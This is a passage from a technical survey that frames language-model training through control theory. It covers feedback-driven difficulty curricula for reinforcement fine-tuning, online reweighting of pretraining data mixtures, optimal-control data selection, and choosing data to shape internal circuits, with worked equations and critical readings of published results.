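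| 3 | 30% | 10% | 0.75 | 1 |
| 4 | 15% | 4% | 1 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 8% | 2% | 1 | 0.25 |

The signal u is the weighted sum of all excesses above the upper thresholds, minus the weighted sum of all shortfalls below the lower ones. The controller then computes

target = 0.5 − 0.5u, limited to between 0.35 and 0.70

new β = 0.7 · old β + 0.3 · target

Take an invented test at step 800, with β still at 0.5 and accuracies of 80%, 50%, 20% and 5%. The first three levels exceed their upper thresholds by 0.20, 0.20 and 0.05, and no level is below its lower threshold. The signal is therefore

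u = 0.25 × 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.20 + 1 × 0.05 = 0.25

The target is 0.5 − 0.125 = 0.375, and the new pace is 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.375 = 0.4625. This moves the centre from 2.12 to 2.18 and raises the share of five-number problems from 17% to 21%.

If the accuracies stay the same, the pace takes three tests, or 300 steps, to cover two thirds of the distance to its target. This smoothing helps prevent the overshoot that infrequent measurement can cause, but 300 steps is almost a fifth of the run.

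The controller widens the spread when the model forgets. For each of two-number and three-number problems, it subtracts the current accuracy from the best so far, then uses the larger drop. The target spread is 0.5 plus this drop, limited to between 0.40 and 0.80, with the same smoothing. A drop of 10 percentage points sets the target to 0.6. Because the controller compares accuracy with the best result so far, one lucky test makes later ones look like forgetting.

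This is proportional control with a smoothed output, so it cannot wind up. When u is zero, the pace gradually returns to the fixed schedule.

### How far the pace and spread can reach

Halfway through training, the bounds on β keep the centre between 1.85 and 2.35 and the share of five-number problems between 6% and 35%. The slowest and fastest paces differ most about 14% of the way through the run, when their centres are three quarters of a level apart. The centre reaches level 3 by the last step whatever the value of β, so the controller can delay the hard problems but cannot keep them from dominating the end of the run.

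It also reaches its maximum speed easily, because any signal of 0.3 or more puts the target at the bound of 0.35. The average accuracies at the end of the ClosedLoopGaussian runs would give a signal of 0.34, so further progress would not change the pace. In three of the four runs, β did fall to between about 0.35 and 0.40.

The spread is an imprecise actuator for reversing forgetting. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.8 halfway through the run increases the share of three-number problems from 7% to 19%, but also that of five-number problems from 17% to 28%. Two-number problems, the easiest, rise only from 1% to 2%, so if the model has forgotten how to solve them, the controller mainly adds practice on other problems.

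### Results from four seeds

Pant and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B using four answers per problem and LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of the full weights. They compared ClosedLoopGaussian with the fixed schedule and with plain GRPO. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the four levels.

| Method | Seed 42 | Seed 43 | Seed 44 | Seed 1 | Mean | Standard deviation |
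|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 43.2 | 47.0 | 7.7 | 7.7 | 26.4 | 21.6 |
| Fixed schedule | 44.5 | 41.9 | 19.2 | 34.3 | 35.0 | 11.4 |
| ClosedLoopGaussian | 45.8 | 58.9 | 25.1 | 39.9 | 42.4 | 14.0 |

Feedback beat the fixed schedule on all four seeds, by 1.3, 17.0, 5.9 and 5.6 points. The 17.0-point gain, on seed 43, is more than half of the total. Treating the four differences as a random sample gives a 95% interval for the average gain of about −3 to 18 points. If the two methods were equally good, the same one would win all four comparisons one time in eight. The researchers also used seed 42 while calibrating the controller, so it is not a clean test.

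Plain GRPO collapsed twice across four seeds, so it can collapse on this task. The results also make it plausible that a curriculum helps prevent this, but they cannot establish how much feedback adds to a fixed schedule, or whether it would add anything on another task or model.

The comparison does not include a faster fixed schedule. The thresholds are constant, so any model that learns normally will start below them and end above them. The controller therefore slows the curriculum slightly at first and speeds it up later. A fixed schedule with that shape might have done as well. Replaying the average course of β and σ without any measurements would separate the benefit of feedback from the benefit of a better schedule.

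The tests also take time. One ClosedLoopGaussian run lasted 12.94 hours, compared with 11.49 for the fixed schedule and 10.82 for plain GRPO. All three generated the same number of training answers, but the fixed schedule could have trained for about 13% longer in the time ClosedLoopGaussian took.

After seeing the results, Pant and colleagues reran seed 43 with the spread locked at 0.5, and accuracy fell from 58.9% to 26.2%. They chose this seed because its controller had moved the most, and they did not run the opposite test, with the pace locked and the spread free. The drop is hard to attribute to the spread alone, because the spread had stayed close to 0.5 in the original run. The locked run also did much worse than the fixed schedule's 41.9% on the same seed, even though it could still adjust its pace. Training may have been unstable enough on this seed for a small change in the data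 to alter the result.

### Sensors that come free with training

Other adaptive curricula avoid separate tests by using the rewards that training already produces. *Efficient Reinforcement Finetuning via Adaptive Curriculum Learning* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduced one called AdaRFT, and *DUMP* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) introduced another. A third is Self-Evolving Curriculum, by Chen and colleagues.

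| Method | What it measures | What it moves |
|---|---|---|
| ClosedLoopGaussian | Accuracy on held-out problems at each level | Pace and spread of the sampler |
| AdaRFT | Average reward on the latest batch | One target difficulty between 0 and 100 |
| DUMP | Average size of the last 300 advantages from each dataset, plus a bonus for rarely sampled datasets | Sampling odds of each dataset |
| Self-Evolving Curriculum | Moving average of the size of the advantages in each category | Sampling odds of each category |

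AdaRFT aims for a reward R of 0.5 and adds 50 · tanh(2(R − 0.5)) to the target difficulty after every batch. If the model solves 70% of a batch, the target rises by 19 points. This is integral control, and the limit on the target prevents windup. In single runs on two models and three mixes of difficulty, AdaRFT's final accuracy was 0.7 to 3.9 points above that of ordinary training with PPO, a reinforcement learning method, and 1.1 to 3.8 points above that of a fixed easy-to-hard schedule. Shi and colleagues report that PPO needed 27 to 72% more steps to match AdaRFT's accuracy partway through the run. These figures omit the labelling of difficulty, for which another model attempted every problem 128 times, producing 1.28 million answers for a training set of 10,000 problems.

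DUMP and Self-Evolving Curriculum measure the strength of the learning signal instead of the success rate p. That strength, 2√(p(1 − p)), is the same at success rates of 5% and 95%. This doesn't matter if the sampler only has to avoid useless problems, but it means a low value can occur either because the model has mastered a category or because it cannot begin to learn it.

On 15 sets of logic problems, DUMP raised the average test reward from 0.90 to 1.17, on a scale from −2 to 2. The reward rose on nine sets, stayed the same on two and fell on four. Self-Evolving Curriculum raised a 3-billion-weight model's accuracy on Countdown problems harder than those in training from 47.9% to 54.2%. With a 7-billion-weight model, it did slightly worse than random order on the same test (55.5% against 56.6%) and on a standard mathematics benchmark (76.1% against 77.4%). *Unveiling Implicit Advantage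 Symmetry* (2026) also found little benefit from Self-Evolving Curriculum, which scored 88.7% on the MATH benchmark, averaged over budgets of 1 to 256 attempts per problem, against 88.8% for plain GRPO.

### A larger test

Koyluoglu's study is a stronger test of adaptive selection than any of these, with 168 runs on mathematics problems. The method sorts problems into nine bins by how many of eight attempts the untrained model got right. For each bin, it estimates how much the rewards within a group currently vary and tracks how uncertain that estimate is. To pick a problem, it draws a random value from each bin's estimate and uses the bin with the highest value, a technique called Thompson sampling. New rewards update the estimates through a Kalman filter, control engineering's standard tool for estimating a state from noisy measurements. The uncertainty of unused bins grows slowly, so the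 sampler eventually tries them again.

Koyluoglu compared the adaptive sampler with uniform sampling at ten combinations of batch size and group size, tuning the learning rate separately for each method. The adaptive sampler did better in seven of the ten. Its average advantage was 0.64 points, 2.5 standard errors from zero. The best accuracy was 42.9% with adaptive sampling and 41.6% with uniform sampling, compared with 37.5% before training. The three combinations where the adaptive sampler did worse all used only four problems per step.

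Tuning the learning rate matters here because the sampler increases the size of the updates. When both methods used a learning rate of 0.00001, the average gain was 0.26 points, and at 0.00002 it was 1.31 points. In a comparison at a single shared rate, the effect of a change in step size can therefore look like a benefit of the curriculum.

Koyluoglu also tested several simpler ways of selecting problems, in a setting with eight problems and eight answers each.

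| Selection | Accuracy | Answers generated per step |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling | 40.24% | 64 |
| Remove always-solved and never-solved problems once, before training | 41.22% | 64 |
| Fixed weights favouring harder but solvable problems | 41.57% | 64 |
| Adaptive sampler | 42.25% | 64 |
| DAPO, which discards groups without a signal after generating them | 42.51% | 137 |

A fixed selection recovered half to two thirds of the adaptive sampler's gain. Each figure averages two runs, and single runs vary by about 0.8 points, so the standard error of a difference is also about 0.8. The adaptive sampler's 0.68-point lead over the fixed weights is within that noise. The evidence is fairly good that selection beats uniform sampling, but much weaker that continuous feedback beats a sensible selection made in advance.

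Across the ten settings, the share of useless groups the sampler removed did not correlate with the gain in accuracy. The sampler did better when the problems in each step covered a wider range of difficulty. But when Koyluoglu deliberately widened the range, accuracy improved much less than expected from this pattern.

The sampler mainly made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve. Compared with uniform sampling, the adaptive sampler raised the share of test problems the model got right in all 16 attempts from 14.2% to 15.1%, while the share it solved at least once went from 75.5% to 75.0%. No sampler can directly raise a problem's pass rate from exactly zero, because showing the problem more often produces no gradient. The model can learn to solve it only if skills from other problems carry over.

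### When the order of problems matters

Mordig, Opedal and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard*, trained several models on artificial arithmetic and logic problems and found that no fixed curriculum was consistently better than random sampling. On one type of arithmetic problem, a small Llama model scored 28% on the hardest tests with an easy-to-hard order and 27% without it.

*Effectiveness of Curriculum Learning Depends on Reward Sparsity and Competing Optima* (Vastola, Huang and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. They analysed a simple learner that must hit a target and varied how close it had to come before it received a useful reward. In their formulas, moving the starting point from three to five target widths away lengthens learning by about 15% if rewards are informative everywhere, but makes it take several hundred times as long if they are informative only near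 the target. In the second case, easier tasks can bring the learner within range of a reward. This would fit both results, since the small Llama model could already solve 39% or more of the problems at every training level of that arithmetic task, while plain GRPO collapsed on two of the four Countdown seeds.

A pass rate of 50% is not always the best set point either. Li, Chen and Lu (2026), in *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far*, regularly re-estimated the difficulty of school mathematics problems during training. Keeping the model on medium problems gave 64.5% accuracy over three seeds. Moving on to somewhat harder ones gave 65.9%, but going one level harder still gave only 64.1%. Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025), in *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, found the largest gains when they trained on the tenth of problems that the untrained model failed most often. Those problems produced a mixture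 of right and wrong answers throughout training, whereas the model soon solved the easy ones every time. So the best problems at the start of training are not necessarily the best for the whole run, and a controller that maximises the current signal does not account for this.

### What a pass rate cannot show

On seed 43, the model trained with ClosedLoopGaussian got fewer three-number puzzles than the model trained with the fixed schedule, but was more accurate on them. It may have learned a general search procedure from the harder puzzles, or number patterns that happen to be common in the easier ones, and either would raise the pass rate.

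This is a failure of observability. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) gives an exact example in which two small networks have identical input-output behaviour but different internal wiring, so no number of test questions can distinguish them. Recording from one internal unit distinguished them at odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials, and recording from four units took about four.

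As with the rescaled ReLU weights earlier, networks with the same outputs may respond differently to the next correction. *Same Function, Different Mechanism* (Lžičař, 2026) compares a lookup table and a shared rule that make the same predictions for addition modulo 5, in which sums wrap around after 4. Small changes to the table can alter its predictions in 100 independent ways, each affecting one case, whereas small changes to the rule can alter them in only 4, each affecting many cases. If one training example corrects a mistake, a model that uses the rule may also improve on other cases, while one that uses the table may not.

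Good performance may still narrow down which internal mechanisms a network could be using. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) reports that networks with the same function can share a compact internal mechanism, such as a single direction for subject-verb agreement in six language models. But finding that direction required access to the models' internals.

A difficulty sampler also cannot directly favour one method over another. If a search procedure and a set of memorised patterns solve the same puzzles, they earn the same reward, and changing the number of puzzles at each level reinforces both. Developers could add puzzles on which the memorised patterns fail, but they would first have to suspect that the model relies on those patterns.

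## Online reweighting of training data

A difficulty sampler chooses among problems that a program can grade, but language models do most of their learning earlier, in pretraining, when they learn to predict text from sources such as web pages, books, code and scientific papers. A data mixture sets each source's share of the training text. The default shares in The Pile, a public collection of 22 sources, were chosen by judgment. Online reweighting adjusts the shares during a training run, using measurements of the model as feedback.

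### Raising the share of a lagging source

A high loss on a source does not show that the model needs more of it, because some text stays unpredictable however long a model trains. Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, therefore measure excess loss, which is how far a model's loss on a source lies above that of a reference model that has already finished training. At every step, they multiply each share by an exponential and rescale the results:

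p_i(t+1) = p_i(t) · exp(s · e_i(t)) / Z

Here p_i is the share of source i, e_i is its excess loss, s is the step size, and Z is the sum of the products, so the new shares add up to one.

For example, two sources might each have a share of 0.5, with excess losses of 0.4 and 0.1 and a step size of 1. The exponentials are 1.492 and 1.105. Multiplying each by 0.5 gives 0.746 and 0.553, and dividing these by their sum, 1.299, gives new shares of about 0.574 and 0.426. Only the difference between the excess losses matters, because adding the same amount to both would multiply both products by the same factor, which cancels in the division.

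Each such step adds 0.3 to the logarithm of the ratio between the shares. Because these steps accumulate, the rule is integral control, like the rule for the KL penalty weight, and the shares can move far. If the excess losses stayed the same for ten steps, the first source would make up 95% of the mixture. To stop a source from vanishing, Xie and colleagues spread 0.1% of the total equally over all sources after each step. With two sources, this keeps each share at or above 0.0005. A source at that floor would return to one half in about 25 steps if the difference were 0.3 in its favour, so windup is limited.

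This loop runs only on a proxy, a model with 280 million weights trained only to produce the shares. Xie and colleagues average the shares over the proxy's run and keep them fixed while they train a model with 8 billion weights, so the large model is trained in open loop. On The Pile, the large model needed 75,000 steps to match the accuracy that the default mixture gave after 200,000, and its final accuracy was 6.5 percentage points higher than with the default mixture. Training the two small models took 8% as much compute as training the large one. The share of one collection of web pages rose from 11% to 61%, while that of scientific papers from arXiv fell from 10.5% to 0.4%. With a larger proxy, a different web collection gained the most, so the procedure does not single out one best mixture.

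Albalak, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Online Data Mixing For Language Model Pre-Training*, moved the feedback loop into the real training run. Online Data Mixing (ODM) treats the data sources as a multi-armed bandit, a set of slot machines with unknown payouts. Each source's payout is its current training loss, which the run already computes. ODM keeps a moving average of these payouts and favours the sources with the highest averages, but samples the others often enough to keep their estimates current. It also divides each payout by the source's share of the mixture to compensate for sampling some sources less often.

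They trained a model with a billion weights on 50 billion tokens from The Pile. ODM reached the final perplexity (the exponential of the loss, so lower is better) of the best fixed mixture they tested in 19% fewer steps, and by their estimate it added 0.000007% to the running time. That fixed mixture came from DoReMi, recalculated for their tokenizer, the program that splits text into pieces. DoReMi's published shares, which Xie and colleagues had calculated with another tokenizer, gave a test perplexity 0.7% worse than The Pile's default shares. A mixture calculated in advance can thus fail after a small change in the set-up, whereas ODM adjusts the mixture using measurements of the model being trained. But ODM's sensor is cruder than DoReMi's, because it would keep favouring a source of random strings, whose loss would always stay high.

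### Identifying the effect of each source

Both methods raise a source's share because of the loss on that same source. But training on code may also help with questions about code, and training on books may help with encyclopedia articles. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Aioli*, include such effects in a simple law:

L_i(t+1) = L_i(t) − Σ_j A_ij p_j(t)

L_i is the loss on source i, and A_ij is how much that loss would fall in one round of training entirely on source j. A is a matrix of gains, whose inputs are the sources' shares of the training data and whose outputs are the falls in loss. The sum of column j, Σ_i A_ij, is the total benefit of source j to all sources. To lower the average loss, a controller should multiply the share of source j by exp(η Σ_i A_ij), where η is the step size.

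DoReMi uses the same update but in effect assumes that A is zero off the diagonal. *Adaptive Data Optimization* (2024) makes the same assumption but estimates the diagonal from curves fitted to each source's loss during the run. Suppose that training on source 1 lowers its own loss by 0.4 and leaves source 2's loss unchanged, while training on source 2 lowers its own loss by 0.1 and source 1's by 0.5. A controller that uses only the diagonal entries, 0.4 and 0.1, moves the shares from 0.5 each to 0.574 and 0.426, as before. The column sums are 0.4 and 0.6, so the shares should move the other way, to 0.45 and 0.55.

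Chen and colleagues compared several methods with stratified sampling, which gives every source the same share. They trained models with 160 million weights on six combinations of two, three or seven sources. The table shows the change in average test perplexity relative to stratified sampling, which gave perplexities between 16.5 and 47.2.

| Method | Extra training runs | Combinations improved, out of 6 | Best change | Worst change |
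|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of ten trial mixtures | 10 | 4 | −0.65 | +0.49 |
| Data Mixing Laws (a curve fitted to trial runs) | 10 | 4 | −0.64 | +1.64 |
| Skill-It (effects measured in runs on one source each) | one per source | 5 | −0.73 | +0.55 |
| DoReMi | 2 | 3 | −0.39 | +6.90 |
| DoGE (effects estimated from gradients) | 1 | 1 | −0.68 | +1.84 |
| Aioli | 0 | 6 | −0.44 | −0.20 |

None of the earlier methods beat equal shares on every combination. To find out why, Chen and colleagues trained copies of a model on many different mixtures and fitted A to the resulting losses. The linear law described the losses well (R² of about 0.95). Skill-It, DoReMi and DoGE had often assumed values of A that were far from the fitted ones. Methods with more accurate values tended to do better, but the correlation was moderate (R² of 0.49).

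In control engineering, system identification means estimating a system's response from data. The earlier methods had a suitable model and a reasonable control rule but estimated this response poorly. The closed loop did not correct this because it fed back losses, while the error was in the controller's estimate of how its adjustments would affect those losses.

Aioli uses part of every round for identification. It trains briefly on several test mixtures in turn, each dominated by one source, and records how every validation loss changes. It repeats the mixtures in shuffled order, so that no source benefits from always coming first, and then solves linear equations for A. The test mixtures provide the persistent excitation that identification requires. If the mixture had stayed at equal shares, the losses would have shown only the average effect of the sources, however long the run lasted.

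Aioli lowered perplexity by only 0.27 on average, less than 1%. Picking the best of ten trial mixtures and keeping it fixed did better than Aioli on four of the six combinations, though it took ten additional runs. This trial method failed on the full set of seven sources, where ten trials cannot cover the possible mixtures. Feedback helped more when the initial mixture was poor. In a second experiment, the other methods chose their mixtures using at most half a run's worth of additional training, and letting Aioli adjust those mixtures during the full run lowered perplexity in 28 of 30 cases, by 1.2 on average.

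### Planning the whole run with optimal control

All the rules so far look one step or one round ahead. Gu, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Data Selection via Optimal Control for Language Models*, presented at ICLR 2025, consider the whole run and choose individual documents instead of sources. The state is the list of network weights w, and the control is a list of scores γ, one for each document n:

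w(t+1) = w(t) − η Σ_n γ_n g_n(w(t))

Here η is the learning rate and g_n is the gradient of the loss on document n. The scores are zero or more, add up to one, and stay constant during the run. The goal is to minimise J(w(1)) + … + J(w(T)), where J is the loss on a small set of text that represents good performance. Adding up J over the run favours data that improves the model early.

Pontryagin's maximum principle, which Mori and colleagues used to schedule replay, gives three conditions that the best scores must meet. The first is that the weights follow the equation above. The second defines a list of sensitivities λ, which one computes backwards from the end of the run:

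λ(t) = λ(t+1) + ∇J(w(t)) − η H(t) λ(t+1), starting from λ(T) = ∇J(w(T))

∇J is the gradient of J, and H is the Hessian of the weighted training loss. Each entry of λ(t) tells how much the sum of J from step t onwards would rise if the corresponding weight were slightly larger at that step. The term with H accounts for the way later training shrinks or enlarges such a change. Under the third condition, the scores must go to the documents with the highest value of

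Σ_t λ(t+1) · g_n(w(t))

Training on a document moves the weights against its gradient, so a large positive sum means the document lowers J over the rest of the run.

Suppose, for example, that a network has a single weight w, which starts at 1, and that J is w²/2. Two documents have equal scores, and their losses are w²/2 and (w − 2)²/2. The first pulls the weight towards 0 and the second pulls it equally hard towards 2, so it stays at 1. With a learning rate of 0.1 and three steps, λ is 1 at the end, 1.9 one step earlier and 2.71 one step before that. The documents' gradients are 1 and −1 at every step, so their totals are 5.61 and −5.61, and the first document's score should increase. The earliest step contributes the most because a change there affects every later value of J.

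The third condition, taken literally, gives the entire score to a single document. Gu and colleagues instead move the scores a limited distance in the direction it indicates.

Solving the conditions exactly would require training the full model forwards, computing λ backwards through the whole run, and repeating both until the scores settle. Gu and colleagues reduce the computation by using a proxy model with 160 million weights and a sample of 160,000 documents. They save five copies of the proxy during the first 50,000 steps of its training. From each copy, they run 100 steps forwards and backwards and update the scores once, then average the five results. They train a second small model to predict the scores from the text of the documents and apply it to a web corpus of 125 billion tokens. They keep 40% of the corpus, adding some randomness to the selection to preserve variety.

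Gu and colleagues used the loss on LIMA, a set of 1,030 instructions with good responses, as J. They then trained models of four sizes on about 50 billion tokens each. The models with a billion weights averaged 51.0% accuracy on nine other tasks with the selected data, 49.3% with random documents and 49.6% with the best competing method. With 1.7 billion weights, the selected data gave the same accuracy for half the training compute. Selecting the data took about a ninth of the compute of that training run, and developers can reuse the selected corpus for other models. When only 50 billion tokens were available, keeping a quarter of them and training on that quarter four times worked best. Gu and colleagues estimate by extrapolation that ordinary training would need 1.8 times as much data to match that result.

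In the paper's own comparisons, looking many steps ahead seems to account for only part of this gain. In one test, accuracy was 43.2% with random documents and 45.0% with the full method, which looks 100 steps ahead. Looking one step ahead still gave 44.6%. Using copies of the proxy from the second half of its training gave only 43.4%, so measuring the effects of documents early in training mattered more than following those effects for many steps.

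The method comes from control theory, but it does not use feedback. Gu and colleagues compute the scores before the large run starts and do not use measurements from that run to change the data, even if the large model responds to a document differently from the proxy.

### Adaptive mixing against a well-chosen fixed mixture

Adaptive mixing often beats default proportions. Its advantage over a carefully chosen fixed mixture is smaller and less certain, and the tests comparing the two are small by the standards of current language models.

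*RegMix-D* (Zhao, Miao et al., 2026) comes closest to separating the benefit of feedback from that of a better schedule, which the ClosedLoopGaussian study could not do. It builds on RegMix, which trains hundreds of tiny models on different fixed data mixtures, fits a formula that predicts the final loss from the mixture, and picks the mixture with the lowest predicted loss. RegMix-D also uses the tiny models' losses partway through training to predict which mixture would help most at each stage. Researchers can use these predictions to set the whole schedule before training, or feed in the large model's measured loss at each of five switching points. The table gives average accuracy on 13 tasks for a model with a billion weights, trained on 25 billion tokens.

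| Mixture | 128 tiny models | 512 tiny models |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed (RegMix) | not reported | 47.41 |
| Schedule planned in advance | 47.93 | 48.09 |
| Schedule with measured losses | 48.15 | 48.44 |

With 512 tiny models, changing the mixture on a planned schedule added 0.68 points and feedback added another 0.35, so about two thirds of the gain came from the schedule. The feedback version has to convert the large model's losses to the scale of the tiny models' losses. The choice of one constant in that conversion shifted the result by up to 0.25 points, which is not much smaller than the gain from feedback.

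A single well-timed measurement may be enough to choose a good data mixture. In *Always Learning, Always Mixing*, Hu, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) train on the natural proportions for the first 20% of a run, then train one LoRA adapter (a set of small added matrices) per source on the current model. They blend the adapters in different proportions to imitate the effect of different mixtures without further training, and fit a curve to the resulting losses to choose the mixture for the rest of the run. On models with 150 to 530 million weights, this lowered average perplexity by 6.3% compared with natural proportions. It also beat OLMix, which chooses a fixed mixture from separate small models, by 5 to 6%. It matched MergeMix, a similar method that also measures the model being trained, with up to 14% less compute. The advantage over OLMix therefore seems to come from measuring the model being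 trained rather than from repeated correction, since the mixture is changed only once.

Papers on mixing differ in their data, model sizes and tests, so their gains are hard to compare. Liang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *DataFlex*, ran ODM and DoReMi in one system, on a model with 1.5 billion weights. After 6 billion tokens, ODM's overall perplexity was slightly worse than with natural proportions. After 30 billion tokens, it was clearly better than with natural proportions or with DoReMi's fixed shares. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with four options, ranged from 25.3% to 26.0% across all these runs, so close to the 25% expected from guessing that it is almost no help in comparing the mixtures. DoReMi, unlike ODM, also has to train a proxy model, and the extra compute depends on the proxy's size. The proxy here had 0.5 billion weights, a third as many as the final model, compared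 with about a thirtieth in the original work. For the same number of training tokens, it therefore adds a much larger share to the compute of the main run.

A controller that has to test each source can add more overhead. *DynamixSFT* (2025) mixes 19 datasets for fine-tuning and, every 50 steps, runs the model without updating its weights, once on each dataset. Each pass takes about a third as long as a training step, so the passes add 19/50 × 1/3, or about 12.7%, to the training time. Earlier adaptive methods for fine-tuning added 139% to 760%.

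A larger test in reinforcement learning found no reliable benefit from adaptive mixtures. In *DataFlex-RL*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train a model with 7 billion weights on mathematics, logic and science problems, with 12 random seeds for each method. Training with equal shares raised average accuracy by 7.76 points. They also tested three adaptive mixtures, one based on DUMP, and every 95% confidence interval for the difference from equal shares included zero. Average accuracy varied by at most 0.61 points across the adaptive and fixed mixtures.

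That result is probably due in part to the controllers' low gain. One controller sets each subject's share in proportion to the exponential of the gap between its average reward and the best subject's. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and one subject trails the other two by 0.5, its share rises only from 33% to 45%. Another controller uses the rate at which rewards change, which is usually much smaller, so its shares would stay close to a third. These small adjustments made no measurable difference, but larger ones might have helped or done harm.

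Developers of at least one large open model, Olmo 3, which has versions with 7 and 32 billion weights, chose a fixed mixture. Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026) describe the method in *Olmix*. They train small models on different mixtures, fit a curve for each of 52 tasks, and solve for the mixture with the best predicted average. In a test on a model with a billion weights, trained on 100 billion tokens, their best mixture matched the final performance of natural proportions in about a third of the steps. An adaptive method would have to improve on a mixture of this quality to justify its extra complexity. The developers did use feedback between runs. Whenever they added or revised sources, they recalculated the affected shares and kept the ratios among the others.

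### Scarce sources and mixed lessons

Because the shares add up to one, a controller can raise one source's share only by lowering others. In the earlier example with two traits, the developers needed one unit of pirate arithmetic and two of plain prose to gain full skill without the style. The shares are therefore one third and two thirds, and the run must last three units, whereas pirate arithmetic alone would take one. If the run lasts only two units, the model gains two thirds of the skill. Shares also cannot be negative, so a controller can dilute an unwanted source or leave it out, but cannot train the model against it.

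A share also doesn't show how much text is available. If code makes up 5% of the available text and a run trains on as many tokens as that text contains, a 40% share means eight passes over the code. Earlier research found that up to about four passes over the same text are nearly as good as new text, and that further passes help less and less. *Olmix* therefore limits repetition when it solves for the mixture. The limit changes the mixture considerably. When it is tight, part of the share that software text would have received goes to literature and other plentiful topics.

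Small experiments also mislead people choosing a mixture when one source is scarce. In *Repetition Mismatch*, Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026) mixed web text with WikiText, which contains 117 million tokens of good Wikipedia articles. At a 10% share, a run of 10 billion tokens would repeat WikiText more than eight times, but a trial a sixteenth as long would use only about half of it, once. Short trials therefore lead people to choose far too much WikiText. For a model with 1.17 billion weights, such a trial missed the best share of web text by 85 percentage points. When Zhou and colleagues also cut WikiText to a sixteenth of its size, so that the trial repeated it as often as the full run would, the error fell to 10 points.

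The gain of a source falls as the run uses up and repeats its text. A feedback controller like Aioli can detect this by measuring again, but it cannot recover the fresh text it has already used. It needs measurements of each source's remaining stock as well as the current losses, because a rule that optimises only for the next round may use up the best text early. ODM has the additional problem that it treats a drop in training loss as successful learning, even when the drop comes from memorising repeated text.

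The shares are also coarse controls, because changing one changes how much the model trains on everything in that source. DoReMi lowered the share of Wikipedia from 9.2% to 7.0%, yet the large model improved on questions drawn from Wikipedia, perhaps because other sources cover some of the same material. Splitting the sources more finely gives a controller more actuators, but also more effects to estimate. A matrix like Aioli's has 49 entries for 7 sources and 4,096 for 64. The rule of thumb in *Olmix* is three small runs for each source plus three more, or 195 runs for 64 sources.

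Splitting the training data more finely helps only if it separates the skills and habits that developers care about. Dividing web text by topic puts arithmetic in pirate speech and arithmetic in plain English into the same group. Gu and colleagues score each document individually, but against a single loss, so a document that teaches arithmetic can get the same score as one that teaches the tone of the reference answers. To tell such documents apart, developers need a more specific measurement, such as a document's effect on one circuit inside the network, or the concepts that separate preferred from rejected answers.

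## Choosing data to build or suppress a circuit

In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) choose training data by its effect on a network's internal mechanism. They call this the dual of interpretability, because they work out which data would produce a desired mechanism, whereas interpretability researchers work out which mechanism a trained network contains. Their method is close to a controllability analysis, because it estimates which internal changes the data can produce and how much the data must change to produce each one.

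### How tightly the loss pins down the weights

The method treats training as Bayesian inference, which gives every possible setting of the weights a probability instead of choosing one setting. These probabilities form the posterior, which favours weights that predict the training data well. A solution can gain probability from a low loss or from having many nearby settings that are almost as good.

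The local learning coefficient, λ, measures how plentiful those neighbouring settings are. Let V(ε) be the volume of settings near a solution whose loss is within ε of the minimum. The coefficient is the number of times this volume halves when ε halves, in the limit of small ε:

λ = −log₂ [V(ε/2) / V(ε)]

*Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) gives two small examples. If the loss is w², the values of w with a loss within ε of the minimum fill an interval of length 2√ε. Halving ε divides this length by √2, so λ is 1/2. Each further weight with its own squared term in the loss adds another 1/2 to λ. But if the loss is a²b², the two weights together have a λ of only 1/2, because a can take any value as long as b is zero. A low λ therefore means that the weights can vary widely with little effect on the loss, as in the ReLU networks whose weights could be rescaled without changing the output.

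For n training examples, the logarithm of the odds that the posterior gives to solution A over solution B is approximately

n(L_B − L_A) + (λ_B − λ_A) log n

where L is the loss of each solution. Suppose that n is 1,000 and that A's coefficient is lower by 1. If the losses are equal, the odds are 1,000 to 1 in favour of A. If A's loss is higher by just 0.01, the first term is −10, and the odds become about 22 to 1 in favour of B. So λ matters most when two solutions fit the data equally well.

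Nobody can compute such volumes directly for a neural network, so researchers estimate λ with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). This is a random walk that starts at the trained weights and takes gradient steps with added noise, while a penalty keeps it close to the starting point. They average how far the loss is above its starting value during the walk and multiply by nβ, where β sets how strongly the loss restrains the walk. For a parabola with one weight and no penalty, the average rise is 1/(2nβ), so the estimate is 1/2, which is the correct value.

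### Predicting a response without retraining

To steer a network, developers also need to know how its internal structure responds to data. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, measure this with susceptibilities. Let φ be some function of the weights, ⟨φ⟩ its average over the posterior, and h the size of a shift in the training data. The susceptibility is

χ = (1/nβ) · ∂⟨φ⟩/∂h = −Cov(φ, ΔL)

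where ΔL is the rate at which the loss changes as the data shift. The covariance makes the method practical. Researchers do not have to retrain the network on shifted data, because they can record φ and ΔL during a random walk around the existing weights and see whether the two rise and fall together.

Baker and colleagues usually set φ to the rise in the overall loss when only the weights of one attention head (a single unit of the attention mechanism) change. They shift the data by giving slightly more weight to one token in one context, so ΔL is the loss on that token minus the overall loss.

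Suppose a walk visits two settings of a head. The overall loss rises by 0.01 at one and by 0.03 at the other, while ΔL is 0 and 0.2. The covariance is 0.001, so the susceptibility is −0.001. Damaging this head raises the loss on the token along with the overall loss, which suggests that the head helps predict the token. A positive susceptibility suggests that the head makes the token less likely, perhaps by making another continuation more likely. Baker and colleagues subtract the average across tokens before interpreting the sign, so these readings are relative to the average token.

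### From a target to a change in the data

Wang and Murfet collect the averages ⟨φ⟩ for several parts of a network in a list μ, which they call structural coordinates. The list h contains the changes in the weights of different kinds of data, and the susceptibilities form a matrix with one row per coordinate and one column per kind of data. For small changes, and ignoring the constant factor nβ,

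dμ = χ dh

This is a gain matrix like the one that Aioli estimates for data sources, except that its outputs are internal quantities instead of losses. To find the data for a desired change dμ, Wang and Murfet invert the relation:

dh = χ† dμ

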